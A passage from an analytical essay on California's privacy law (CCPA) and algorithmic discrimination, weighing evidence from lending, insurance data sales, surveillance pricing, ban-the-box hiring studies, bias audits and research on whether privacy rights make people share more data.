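The limit also applies only if the consumer asks for it, whereas the proposed ban on selling sensitive data, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have protected people who never ask. Schneider finds that privacy can work as a defence against discrimination under certain conditions, but her main reservation is that relying on it risks putting extra burdens on people who are already at risk. In the example, minority applicants have to file requests with a grocery chain, an app and a broker to get the treatment that other applicants get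 without effort.

### Finding out what happened

People often don't know that an algorithm was used to judge them, and access rights could help them find out. The Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to Congress on Civil Rights and Privacy* (2019) calls for a right to see, correct and delete both personal data and the inferences businesses draw from it. The CCPA grants most of this. An applicant who asks the grocery chain and the app for her data might find that the chain has mixed up her purchases with a neighbour's, and she can have the record corrected before anyone buys it.

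The right is much less useful for proving discrimination. The lender's own file on her falls under the exemption for financial data, so she would see what the grocery chain and the app recorded but not how the lender used it. Even if she could see that file, it would not be enough. Suppose the lender rejects 30% of minority applicants and 20% of equally creditworthy others. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level would take results from about 290 people in each group. A single applicant can't collect that many, though a civil-rights organisation might.

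The 2019 letter also asks for a right to sue, on the grounds that marginalised communities have not been able to rely on the government to protect them. The CCPA gives people this right only for certain data breaches, so an applicant who discovers that the app ignored her opt-out can only complain to the Agency or the Attorney General and hope that one of them takes her case. She also learns nothing from her right to request her data unless she uses it.

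### Data given for one service and used in another

The purpose limits in section 7002 are the most promising part of the law for this argument because they protect people even if they take no action. The limits depend largely on what customers would reasonably expect, and a driver who shares her location to get roadside help does not expect it to affect the price of her insurance.

In a case against General Motors (GM), California's Attorney General alleged that from 2020 to 2024 the company sold the names, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. GM had collected the data through OnStar, its service for directions and emergencies, and had denied in its privacy policy that it sold any driving or location data. The brokers wanted to build a driver-rating product for insurers. Most of the complaint was conventional,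 but the counts on purpose limits and on keeping data too long were new, according to DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026).

GM agreed in May 2026 to pay $12.75 million, subject to court approval. It also agreed to stop selling driving data to such brokers for five years and to delete most of the driving data it had kept. GM made about $20 million from these sales nationwide, so the penalty is probably larger than its earnings from Californians' data.

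But the Attorney General's investigation found that the sales had not raised Californians' premiums, probably because the state's insurance law forbids insurers to use driving data in setting rates. That ban already applied when the sales began. The CCPA did not keep premiums down, and the state penalized the sales under it only years later. In other states the data did affect what drivers paid, according to Washington's attorney general, whose office co-led a separate case by 36 states. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that GM settled that case for $220 million in October.

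A rule on what decision-makers may use works even if the data leaks. Prince and Schwarcz list a ban on discrimination based on any factor the law has not approved as one potentially effective strategy. California's unions have also sought to regulate decisions directly, sponsoring SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

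In the lender example, section 7002 would apply to the grocery chain and the app. Neither could easily argue that its customers expected their purchases or movements to be used in a credit decision. The applicant does not have to do anything, but an enforcer has to notice the practice. CalPrivacy began investigating connected cars in 2023, and the case against GM developed only after the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that carmakers were passing driving data to insurers.

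### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Anti-discrimination law may protect minority applicants whom a lender marks down, but much depends on whether they have to prove intent. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, they do not. A neutral rule that falls harder on a protected group is unlawful if the lender has no legitimate business reason for it. The doctrine suits machine learning well, because a model can disadvantage a protected group by penalising customers of one grocery chain, even if nobody at the lender intended it.

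Federal regulators have now abandoned the disparate impact doctrine for most consumer lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed deleting the test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The final rule appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

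The CFPB argues that the act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed claims based on effects. Critics say this reverses five decades of consistent interpretation. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the rule "an open invitation" to banks and technology firms to discriminate by race. The bureau had already changed its practice by then. It told Congress in the spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Such evidence, for example an email in which a manager asks for fewer minority borrowers, is unlikely to exist where a model picked up a discriminatory pattern from old loans.

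Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws that recognise the doctrine remain in force, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The CFPB's rule matters most for personal loans, credit cards, car loans and some small-business credit.

Courts may also reject the rule. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Rouzer supports the plaintiffs' case with the finding that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar incomes and credit scores.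 This is evidence that unequal treatment persists, but mortgages are the type of loan that the rule affects least.

Cofone expected privacy rules to be especially useful in a political climate like this one. A rule that blocks a proxy protects people from a neutral-looking policy without anyone having to prove its effects or the intent behind it. This is a good argument for privacy rules in general but a weaker one for the CCPA, because the gap in federal protection is widest in consumer lending. There, the CCPA's exemptions leave a borrower like Ana with rights only against the shops and apps that first collect her data.

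### Prices set for one shopper

Retailers have no such exemption, so the CCPA applies more strongly when a shop uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. Critics call this surveillance pricing, but retailers prefer the term "personalised pricing". Suppose a furniture chain's model predicts that people who live far from other furniture shops will accept higher prices. If those people mostly belong to one ethnic group, that group pays more, even though the model has no data on ethnicity.

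A customer can ask the chain to delete her history, which leaves the chain with less data for setting her price. Opting out of the sale of her data helps less, because it only stops other companies from selling her data to the chain. If she does nothing, she will probably never know whether her price was different, because shoppers rarely compare the prices they see.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has turned to the purpose limits instead. In January 2026 he wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels with a large online presence to ask how they use browsing history, location, demographics and other data to set prices. His office's theory is that this use of data may violate the CCPA because customers may not expect it. The California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) cites a Consumer Reports investigation of the delivery company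 Instacart, which found that prices for the same item differed by as much as 23% between customers. Instacart has since said that it no longer offers the technology that let grocers vary prices in this way. The findings do not establish that personal data caused the variation or that any ethnic group paid more.

Under the purpose-limit theory, an enforcer does not have to compare what different groups pay, which makes a case easier to bring. But a retailer that clearly announces individual prices changes what its customers expect, and so has a better defence under section 7002, even if its prices still burden one group the most.

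Legislators tried to restrict surveillance pricing directly with AB 2564. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported the bill. Schwartz (2026) writes in the group's *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* that such pricing grows out of the mass collection of browsing and location data. State senator Catherine Blakespear gave the example of a new father who searches for a baby thermometer late at night and gets the highest price a retailer thinks he will pay. The California Retailers Association replied that the bill was too broad and put loyalty schemes and individual discounts at risk. Blakespear answered that shops had offered discounts for most of modern history without surveillance.

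Novak (2026) reports in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* that the bill passed both houses but missed the midnight deadline on 31 August 2026 for one more vote it needed in the Assembly. Maryland had become the first state with a ban in April, but its law covers only grocery stores, and activists say it has large loopholes. The retailers' association says it would accept a California law against using personal information to charge people unfairly high prices, as long as discounts that customers have chosen stay legal. The next legislative session opens on 7 December 2026 and Newsom's term ends in early January, so any new bill would almost certainly go to his successor.

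## The case that withholding data can make discrimination worse

Withholding a fact about an applicant prevents unfair treatment only if decision-makers don't try to guess it. Often they do guess, using what they can still see, such as race, sex or address. Missing data can also skew the records a model learns from and prevent an auditor from finding out whether the model is biased. Much of the evidence for these problems comes from hiring, where "ban the box" laws stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal convictions.

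### Judging people by the average of their group

Statistical discrimination means judging a person by the average of their group because information about the person is missing, and it requires no hostility towards the group. Strahilevitz (2008), in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, describes an employer who wants to avoid people with criminal records but cannot look the records up. The employer hires a white woman over an equally qualified Black man because more Black men than white women have been through the criminal justice system. A Black man who has never broken the law then loses the job because of other people's crimes.

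The same thing can happen in lending. A hypothetical lender approves anyone who is at least 90% likely to repay. Good risks repay 95% of the time and poor risks 75%. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and good risks make up 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

If the lender can see individual histories, it approves every good risk and refuses everyone else. Without the histories, it has only the group averages, which are 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91% for group A and 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85% for group B, so it approves all of group A and none of group B. If it cannot see group membership either, it estimates the same 88% chance for every applicant and approves no one.

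| What the lender can see | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual histories | 800 | 500 |
| Group membership only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing the histories costs 500 good risks in group B their loans and gives loans to 200 poor risks in group A. Hiding group membership as well makes the treatment equal, but then 1,300 good risks go without. (Fair-lending law forbids the lender to use race in this way, but a postcode may serve almost as well.)

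The result depends on the cut-off. If the lender approved anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, missing histories would help group B, because its 85% average would meet the cut-off and all 1,000 applicants would get loans instead of 500. Withholding data hurts a group when the cut-off is above the group's average and can help when it is below.

Lenders can also respond by adjusting interest rates. Suppose a defaulter repays nothing and the lender only needs to break even. A low-risk borrower whose history the lender can see pays 5.3% interest. If the lender can't see it, she pays 9.9% if she is in group A and 17.6% if she is in group B, although she is equally likely to repay in either group.

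Strahilevitz concludes that governments should release more information about individuals, including all adult criminal convictions and more about bankruptcies. He also counts restrictions on data brokers among the privacy rules that undermine anti-discrimination law. But he attaches two conditions to disclosure. The information must be accurate, and decision-makers who guess about people based on their group must far outnumber those who are hostile to the group, because a hostile employer with enough information about an applicant can always find an acceptable reason to reject them. He would also keep private any fact that makes someone a member of a protected class, such as HIV status, even if employers then guess at the HIV status of gay men.

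Much of the CCPA is compatible with these conditions. The rights to see and correct data make that data more accurate, and the law's list of sensitive personal information includes health and religion. Strahilevitz's argument counts mainly against the rights to delete ordinary data and to stop its sale.

### What happened when employers stopped asking about convictions

Strahilevitz relied mostly on a 2006 survey by the economists Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll, who asked employers about their latest hire for a job that needed no degree. Among firms that checked criminal records, 24% had hired a Black worker, compared with 14.8% of those that did not. The difference was larger among employers who said they would not hire ex-offenders, which fits the theory that firms that did not check were using race as a substitute for criminal records. But firms that choose to run checks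 may differ from those that don't in ways a survey does not capture.

Ban-the-box laws provided a better test. They remove the question about convictions from the application form, though employers can still check later. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect there in 2015. The applicants were all men aged 21 or 22 seeking entry-level work, mostly in restaurants and shops. Each store received two applications, one under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively white one. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, had a felony conviction.

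About a third of the applications went to employers that asked about convictions until the law stopped them. Most of the others went to employers that had never asked, so the law did not change their forms. Agan and Starr subtracted the change in callbacks at these unaffected employers from the change at the affected ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that altered hiring at both kinds of employer, such as the time of year.

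Employers that asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without. Before ban-the-box laws stopped these employers from asking, their white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants. Afterwards, white applicants received 43% more, according to the published version of *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (45% in the 2016 draft). Black applicants with clean records received fewer callbacks than before, while white applicants with convictions received more.

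The published article attributes the change to employers overestimating how much conviction rates differ by race. The lender in the example above knew the true averages, but an employer who overestimates the difference will reject Black applicants more often than those averages would imply. Missing information can therefore do more harm than the simple theory predicts.

Studies disagree about whether the effect on callbacks extended to employment. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 5.1%, as the economics site Econofact reports, but Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that Black men's employment rose. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) reran Doleac and Hansen's analysis of two national surveys after correcting mistakes in how it had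 coded the laws. The fall in employment still appeared in the smaller survey, but the much larger one no longer showed a clear effect. The callback experiment is good evidence that employers used race to guess at criminal records when they chose whom to call, but it remains unclear whether the laws reduced Black men's employment.

In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part I*, law professor Noah Zatz argues that critics who cite these findings wrongly blame the law that hid the records for an effect of employers' racial stereotyping. He is right about the blame, and the employers' response is also illegal. But legislators still have to predict how employers will behave, and Agan and Starr note that the ban on this kind of discrimination is famously hard to enforce.

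Strahilevitz argues that the case for releasing information is stronger where civil-rights enforcement is weak. When employers have little fear of lawsuits, many already use race as a proxy for a criminal record, and publishing conviction records gives them better information. If employers do fear lawsuits, many will stop screening for convictions altogether, and publishing the records would only give them a lawful way to start rejecting ex-offenders.

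### Why the CCPA differs from ban the box

The CCPA does not cover most of the records at the centre of this debate. Convictions and bankruptcies are public records, and credit reports come under federal law. An employer who buys a background check in California sees the same convictions whether or not the applicant has opted out of data sales.

The CCPA also lets each person choose whether to withhold data, whereas ban the box hid every applicant's record. In the lending example, a good risk in group B could show the lender her history and get the loan. If every good risk did so, the lender would conclude that anyone who withheld their history was a poor risk, and group membership would no longer matter.

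That only works if people have a particular decision in mind when they withhold data. Someone who switches on an opt-out preference signal to avoid ads is unlikely to be thinking about a loan she may want in three years. The lender won't know why her purchase history is missing, and may fill the gap with the average for her ZIP code.

A borrower who withholds her data loses little if she has a long credit record, because the CCPA does not remove it. A recent immigrant without one could lose more, since regular payments to shops and phone companies may be the only evidence that she pays on time. Similarly, in hiring, Econofact reports that bans on employers checking applicants' credit histories lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 7% to 16%. Employers had presumably used those histories to reject people, but some Black applicants were better off when employers could see them.

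### When one group opts out more than another

Opting out can also affect people who have not opted out, because it changes the records a model learns from. Suppose a recruitment platform trains a model to predict which applicants will stay in a job for a year. It has 8,000 records from group A and 2,000 from group B. A long commute lowers the chance of staying by 12 percentage points in group A but makes no difference in group B, perhaps because most people in group B are used to travelling far for work.

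If long commutes are equally common in both groups, a simple model that is not given group membership will learn roughly the average effect, weighted by the number of records. It deducts 9.6 points from everyone with a long commute, which is nearly right for group A but far too much for group B. If half of group B delete their records before training and nobody in group A does, the deduction rises to 10.7 points, which makes predictions slightly worse for the members of group B who kept their records.

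The increase is small because group B was already a minority in the data. Even if 90% of group B's members deleted their records, the deduction would reach only 11.7 points. In this example, uneven deletion adds a little to an error that would mostly exist even if nobody deleted anything.

Which people delete their records matters more. Suppose that 1,400 of the 2,000 people in group B stayed in their jobs for a year, a rate of 70%. If 500 of those 1,400 delete their records and nobody else does, the rate in the remaining data falls to 60%, and the model may give lower scores to the neighbourhoods where group B lives. If 300 of the people who quit delete theirs instead, the rate rises to 82%, which overstates how often people in the group stay in their jobs. Genest and Williams warned that people who opt out may differ in hidden ways like this from those whose data remain. Collecting more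 records in the same way would not correct this distortion.

The direction and size of the bias are therefore hard to predict. The size also depends on how many people use their rights at all. Lenders mostly avoid the problem because borrowers cannot use the CCPA to delete their loan files. It is more likely to affect retailers, recruiters, and companies that train models on purchased data.

A developer can offset uneven numbers by giving the remaining records more weight. If the platform counts each of group B's 1,000 remaining records twice, the deduction for a long commute goes back to 9.6 points. But it can do this only if it knows which records belong to group B.

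### Finding bias without a record of race or sex

An auditor likewise cannot compare how a model treats women and men without knowing or estimating each person's gender.

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) audits 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 on a large American online lending platform whose software approves and prices loans without human involvement. The platform had no record of its borrowers' race because US law forbids lenders to collect it for loans other than mortgages. It therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

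The test compares the profits on loans to each group. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so its loans to each group should earn about the same return. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group for its risk. Comparing default rates would be less reliable, because they can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same standard to both. For example, if a lender correctly approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, a group with many members at 9% will default more often than a group with many at 2%.

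Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform therefore gave Black borrowers and men relatively good terms and overcharged women.

Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gaps in profit and found evidence against both. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so it could have accepted lower profits from groups it considered safe, but its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated profits as if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, so it is unlikely that some groups were simply better at shopping around.

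The most likely cause is miscalibration, meaning that predicted risks do not match actual default rates. The platform would not release its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same data, leaving out race and sex. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. The platform's own prices showed the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

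When Coots and colleagues added the estimates of race and sex to the model, its predictions matched the default rates of every group. They calculated that a lender using this model would approve about 1.5 percentage points more women and about 3 points fewer Black applicants, and would charge the Black applicants it approved 0.8 points more interest.

The platform could not lawfully use that model. Fair-lending law forbids disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, even if doing so improves the prediction. With the corrected model, a man and a woman with identical finances would get different interest rates because of their sex. Agan and Starr cite a 1978 employment case in which the Supreme Court applied the same principle, holding that an employer could not base pension benefits on the prediction that women live longer.

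Coots and colleagues thought that leaving the model uncorrected was also legally risky, because the unexplained price gaps might count as disparate impact. That risk has been lower since July 2026, when the federal credit rules dropped their effects test, but a lender still may not use sex to remove the overcharge.

The study is good evidence that an auditor needs some information about protected characteristics. Without the estimates, nobody would have known that the platform was overcharging women. The study offers less support for the broader claim that hiding such characteristics harms disadvantaged groups, because hiding sex from the model cost women money but hiding race helped Black borrowers. Federal law hid both, so repealing the CCPA would not have changed either result.

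### Whether the CCPA gets in an auditor's way

The CCPA does not forbid businesses to collect data on race. Strahilevitz recounts that in 2003 California voters rejected an initiative that would have stopped the government from collecting such data. Under the CCPA, a business that lawfully holds racial data can use it to test a model for bias until a consumer asks the business to limit the use of her sensitive information. After that, the business can use her data for this purpose only if bias testing counts as one of the permitted uses.

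Section 7027 of the regulations published by CalPrivacy lists eight such uses. Bias testing is not among them by name, but several come close:

- **Resisting illegal actions.** A business may use a consumer's ethnicity "to investigate claims of racial discrimination". In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency clarified that this exception covers illegal acts directed at consumers as well as at the business. It probably covers an audit that follows a complaint, but a routine test that nobody has asked for is a harder case.
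- **Checking quality.** A business may use sensitive data to verify or improve its own product or service. The regulations give the example of a car rental company that uses driving licences to test whether its software reads them correctly. Testing whether a scoring model is equally accurate for Black and white applicants is a similar exercise.
- **Not inferring characteristics.** A business may process sensitive data if its purpose is not to infer anything about the consumer. This could cover an audit that sorts applicants by the race they reported themselves. It fits badly with the method used on the lending platform, which works by inferring each person's race from a name and address.

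The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. A company that kept a separate table for audits, closed to the staff who build the model, would have a good argument under the quality exception. Until the Agency or a court confirms that reading, a cautious lawyer might still advise leaving out everyone who has asked for the limit.

That would make the audit smaller but wouldn't prevent it. The regulations also allow a business to let consumers choose which specific uses to allow, as long as it offers a single option to limit all of them. A recruiter could therefore ask applicants to let it use their ethnicity only for bias tests. If an applicant refuses, the recruiter generally has to wait a year before asking again.

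Auditors can also get around the problem by using deidentified data, which the CCPA does not cover. To compare approval rates, an auditor needs each applicant's group, the model's decision and perhaps a few facts about risk, but not names or addresses. Checking whether the model was right also requires each applicant's later outcome, so someone has to link the records before removing the identities. The more detail the auditor keeps, the easier it is to identify a person, especially in a small group.

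The CCPA therefore usually allows businesses to test for bias but does not require them to. A draft of the risk assessment rules would have required businesses to identify certain evaluations of their automated decision systems, along with related policies and training, but the Agency deleted that requirement in 2025. The final rules mention policies against unlawful discrimination only as an example of a safeguard that a business may consider.

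## The case that control over data makes people share more

Privacy rights could leave businesses with more data, although the arguments from cost and from missing data both assume they leave businesses with less. If people withhold data because they fear what a company will do with it, a law that restricts the company may persuade them to share. Companies would then have more data for training AI, and protecting people would not have to hold back innovation.

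### How a right to withdraw could produce more data

Suppose, with invented numbers, the furniture chain offers Ana discounts worth $20 a year if she joins a loyalty scheme that records her purchases. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain will sell the records to someone who uses them against her, costing her $250. Her expected loss is $25, so she declines. If she can tell the chain not to sell her records and thinks this halves the chance, her expected loss falls to $12.50 and she joins. A right to have the records deleted later has a similar effect, because she can use it if she comes to distrust the chain.

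The right changes the decision only for people who were close to joining. A shopper with an expected loss of $5 would have joined anyway, and one whose expected loss falls from $100 to $50 still refuses. Some existing members will use their new rights to take data back, so the total amount of data shared could rise or fall.

Any extra data goes mainly to the business that collects it, since Ana can join the scheme and still opt out of sales. This helps companies that rely on data they collect themselves more than those that buy data from others. The extra data could also make datasets more representative if the people who start sharing differ from those who already did. A study of fintech lending applies the same reasoning to mortgage borrowers.

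Research on why people disclose data gives the mechanism mixed support. People often say they value privacy and then give data away for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment in which uncertainty about risk, rather than the temptation of an immediate reward, explained such choices. If that is right, a law that makes the risk smaller or clearer should affect what people share. But when Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of social network users, they found that users who worried more about privacy disclosed more rather than less, as expected, perhaps because people who post a lot have more to worry about.

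### Whether people know their rights and trust them

A right can reassure only people who know they have it. In a survey reported by Consumer Federation of America (2022), 63% of Californians said they had asked at least one business not to sell their data. Of the rest, 42% did not know they could, which is about 16% of everyone surveyed. Fewer people seem to know about their rights over data held by brokers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026), about a quarter of the brokers registered in the state had reported receiving no deletion requests, and CalPrivacy was visiting farmers' markets to tell residents about their rights.

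People also have to believe that companies will comply. *Privy* (2026) describes a small trial of a tool that helps people use their privacy rights. The tool made participants more confident, but doubts remained. When reminded that the law obliges companies to comply, one participant replied, "Yeah, I know, but who's going to do that?" People who make requests seem to have better experiences than this doubt suggests. The Consumer Federation of America's *CCPA Privacy Rights Survey* (2022) covered 1,507 adults, and 73% of those who had asked to see or delete their data were at least somewhat satisfied with the response.

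Control over data can make people share more only if they had been withholding some, which is easier to judge from their behavior than from what they say.

### More receipts after January 2023

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from *In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025), a Marketing Science Institute working paper about an American app that gives users points, redeemable for gift cards, for uploading shopping receipts. The CPRA's new rights and a similar law in Virginia took effect on 1 January 2023. The study tracked 15,806 people who had all started using the app in the first week of October 2022, and it covered 21 weeks of their activity.

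An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison is reliable only if, without the laws, users in California and Virginia would have followed the same trend as users elsewhere. In this sample, the trends already differed in October. Demirci and colleagues therefore weighted some users in other states and some of the earlier weeks more heavily, so that the comparison group closely tracked the Californians and Virginians before the laws took effect. They treated the gap that opened afterwards as the effect of the laws.

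By this method, the laws increased uploads by 9.2%, or 0.38 receipts per user per week. A second method, which matches users on their observed characteristics, gave an increase of 5.4%. Users also shared receipts from a wider range of shops. The increase was 6.5% for department stores but only 1.7% for health-related shops, so people remained more careful with sensitive purchases. Demirci and colleagues found no significant change in the app's rewards or in what people in the two states spent, either of which could have explained the extra receipts.

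They also split the users by how much they had uploaded before the laws took effect:

| Users | Receipts per week before | Increase | Extra receipts per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.13 | 9.2% | 0.38 |
| Below the median | 0.84 | 6.8% | 0.06 |
| Above the median | 7.48 | 0.6% | 0.04 |

The larger percentage increase among light users fits the idea that the laws reassured people who had been holding back. But the effects for light and heavy users are hard to reconcile with the effect for all users, because they average 0.05 receipts a week, about an eighth as much. Demirci and colleagues built a separate comparison group for each estimate and warn against comparing the estimates directly. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that the 9.2% estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison group, and that the true effect may be much smaller.

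The Consumer Expenditure Survey, a national government survey of household spending, provides similar evidence from outside the app. After January 2023, the share of spending questions that people answered, previously about 96%, rose by 1.5 percentage points in California and Virginia relative to other states. The rise was 3.3 points among people who had previously answered fewer questions. Respondents also became 5 points less likely to raise privacy concerns, which about 14% had done before.

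Both results rest on only two states, so anything else that changed there in January 2023 could have contributed. Everyone in the app sample had also agreed to trade receipts for rewards, which leaves out the people most reluctant to share. Demirci and colleagues found no similar change in the survey after the 2018 act took effect in 2020. This weakens the argument that control makes people share more, because the 2018 act first gave Californians the rights to delete their data and stop its sale.

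Demirci and colleagues calculate that the app could have obtained the same 0.38 extra receipts by raising its average reward by about two points per offer, worth $0.002. They take this as a sign that privacy protection can motivate people as well as money does. But the extra data would also have been very cheap to buy, so even the full 9.2% is a small benefit to weigh against the costs of compliance.

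### Fewer health products bought online

A privacy law can also alert people to risks they had not thought about. Zhuang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Convenience vs. Confidentiality*, examined 41,899 shopping trips on which Californian households bought vitamins or specialised health products between May 2017 and April 2018. They compared trips before and after 3 January 2018, the date they give for the CCPA's announcement.

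On average, 15.6% of the trips were online. That share fell by an estimated 8.6 percentage points around 3 January and then recovered. In a window of about ten days, it fell by 10.9 points more for sensitive products, such as sexual-enhancement and weight-control pills, than for ordinary vitamins. Over the full year, the difference was only 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the announcement was a "wake-up" call, and that people later forgot about it or tired of going to the shops.

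The date is a serious problem for this conclusion. LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018), a record of the bill that became the CCPA, shows that the bill sat in the state Senate's inactive file from September 2017 until 21 June 2018. Legislators introduced the privacy act that day, according to Hunton's *California Assembly Bill Aims to Avert State Ballot Initiative Related to Privacy* (2018). Mactaggart's ballot campaign was already under way in January, so some shoppers may have heard of it, but the legislature did not announce a privacy law that month.

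Christmas and New Year are a simpler explanation for the change. When Zhuang and colleagues estimated its date from the shopping data alone, they got 26 December 2017. They suggest that early media coverage explains this date, but shopping habits change at that time of year anyway, and New Year's resolutions could affect weight-control products more than vitamins. The study has no other state for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the season from that of the law. Zhuang and colleagues do report more Google searches for the act after 3 January, although they acknowledge that the search volume was low.

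### Reassurance and alarm from the same law

Privacy law could have caused both the drop in online shopping in 2018 and the increase in sharing after 2023. When a privacy law is announced, people learn that companies collect their data but gain no means of stopping it. By 2023, Californians had rights they could use, and the receipt app had added controls that let users see their data, delete it and opt out of its sale.

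Genetic testing provides stronger evidence that privacy laws can have both effects. Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, combined about 81,500 responses to national health surveys from 2000, 2005 and 2010 with changes in state law. More people took genetic tests for cancer risk where patients gained control over whether others could pass on their genetic data, and fewer did where the law required informed consent before testing.

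Testing fell under the consent laws partly because hospitals became less likely to offer the tests. The laws on sharing data with others had no such effect on hospitals, so Miller and Tucker attribute the rise in testing to patients feeling reassured. State laws against genetic discrimination made no difference to testing rates. This suggests that people respond more to control over who receives their data than to a promise that nobody will misuse it.

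The CCPA gives people control, through a right to stop the sale of their data, and notice, by requiring businesses to say what they collect. Whether control or notice has the stronger effect on sharing probably depends on how sensitive the data is. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid's *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR* describes an experiment at a European telecoms company that began asking for consent in the form EU privacy law requires. Customers agreed to more uses of their data, but the increase was smaller for sensitive uses.

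The shopping study adds little because its central date is wrong. A privacy law can plausibly alarm people, but the genetic-testing results are better evidence of this.

### Sharing more than the protection justifies

People may also share more because they feel in control, even if the risk has not fallen. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested this in three experiments with university students.

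In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for profiles on a planned campus website. Half learned that the site would publish their profiles, and half that it would publish a random 50% of profiles. Random selection made exposure less likely but left students without control over whether their profiles appeared. Students facing random selection answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% among those certain of publication.

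The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could see the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if both students and teaching staff could read the answers. When publication was certain, the wider audience made much less difference. Control over publication seems to have distracted students from who would read their answers.

The third experiment is closest to a privacy law. Researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. One group knew that answering a question meant allowing the researchers to publish the answer. Other groups could answer and then tick a box to allow publication. The box gave students an extra chance to refuse, yet it raised the share of answers they released by about 25 percentage points, and by 36 points when each question had its own box. In one group, students could also choose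 whether to release their sex, age and country of birth, and all of them agreed, although this would make them much easier to identify.

These were small groups of students answering surveys, and Brandimarte and colleagues accept that no objective standard exists for how much disclosure is too much. They claim that people reacted strongly to how a choice was presented and barely to changes in the actual risk. The Consumer Expenditure Survey results may be another example. People in California and Virginia became more open with government interviewers, although the new laws did not apply to the survey.

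Sharing more data therefore does not always benefit the people who share it. Ana joined the loyalty scheme because she thought that opting out would cut the chance of harm from 10% to 5%. If it really falls only to 9%, perhaps because the chain can still use her purchases to set her own prices, her expected loss is $22.50, which is more than the $20 discount. The chain gets the same data to train its model either way. Companies can also encourage this mistake. The American Marketing Association's *Persuasion vs. Transparency* (2025) reports that European rules requiring consent may push firms towards persuasive requests, and that retailers with physical shops rely on persuasion more than purely digital businesses do.

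The receipt app makes its money from brands that pay to promote products and learn what people buy. A Californian who uploads more receipts because the law reassures her, but never opts out, gives the app more data to sell.

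## How much data the law actually removes from use

All four views of the CCPA depend on the assumption that it changes what data businesses hold or can buy. How much it changes this data depends on how many people use their rights and how many businesses comply with their requests. If 10% of a shop's customers opted out of the sale of their data and the shop complied with only half of their requests, it would still sell the data of 95% of its customers.

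### How many people make requests

A website's design greatly affects how many visitors opt out. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan, 2023) cites an early study by O'Connor and colleagues in which 12.2% of people opted out when the site showed a banner, but only 1.4% did when it put a link at the bottom of the page, the most common design.

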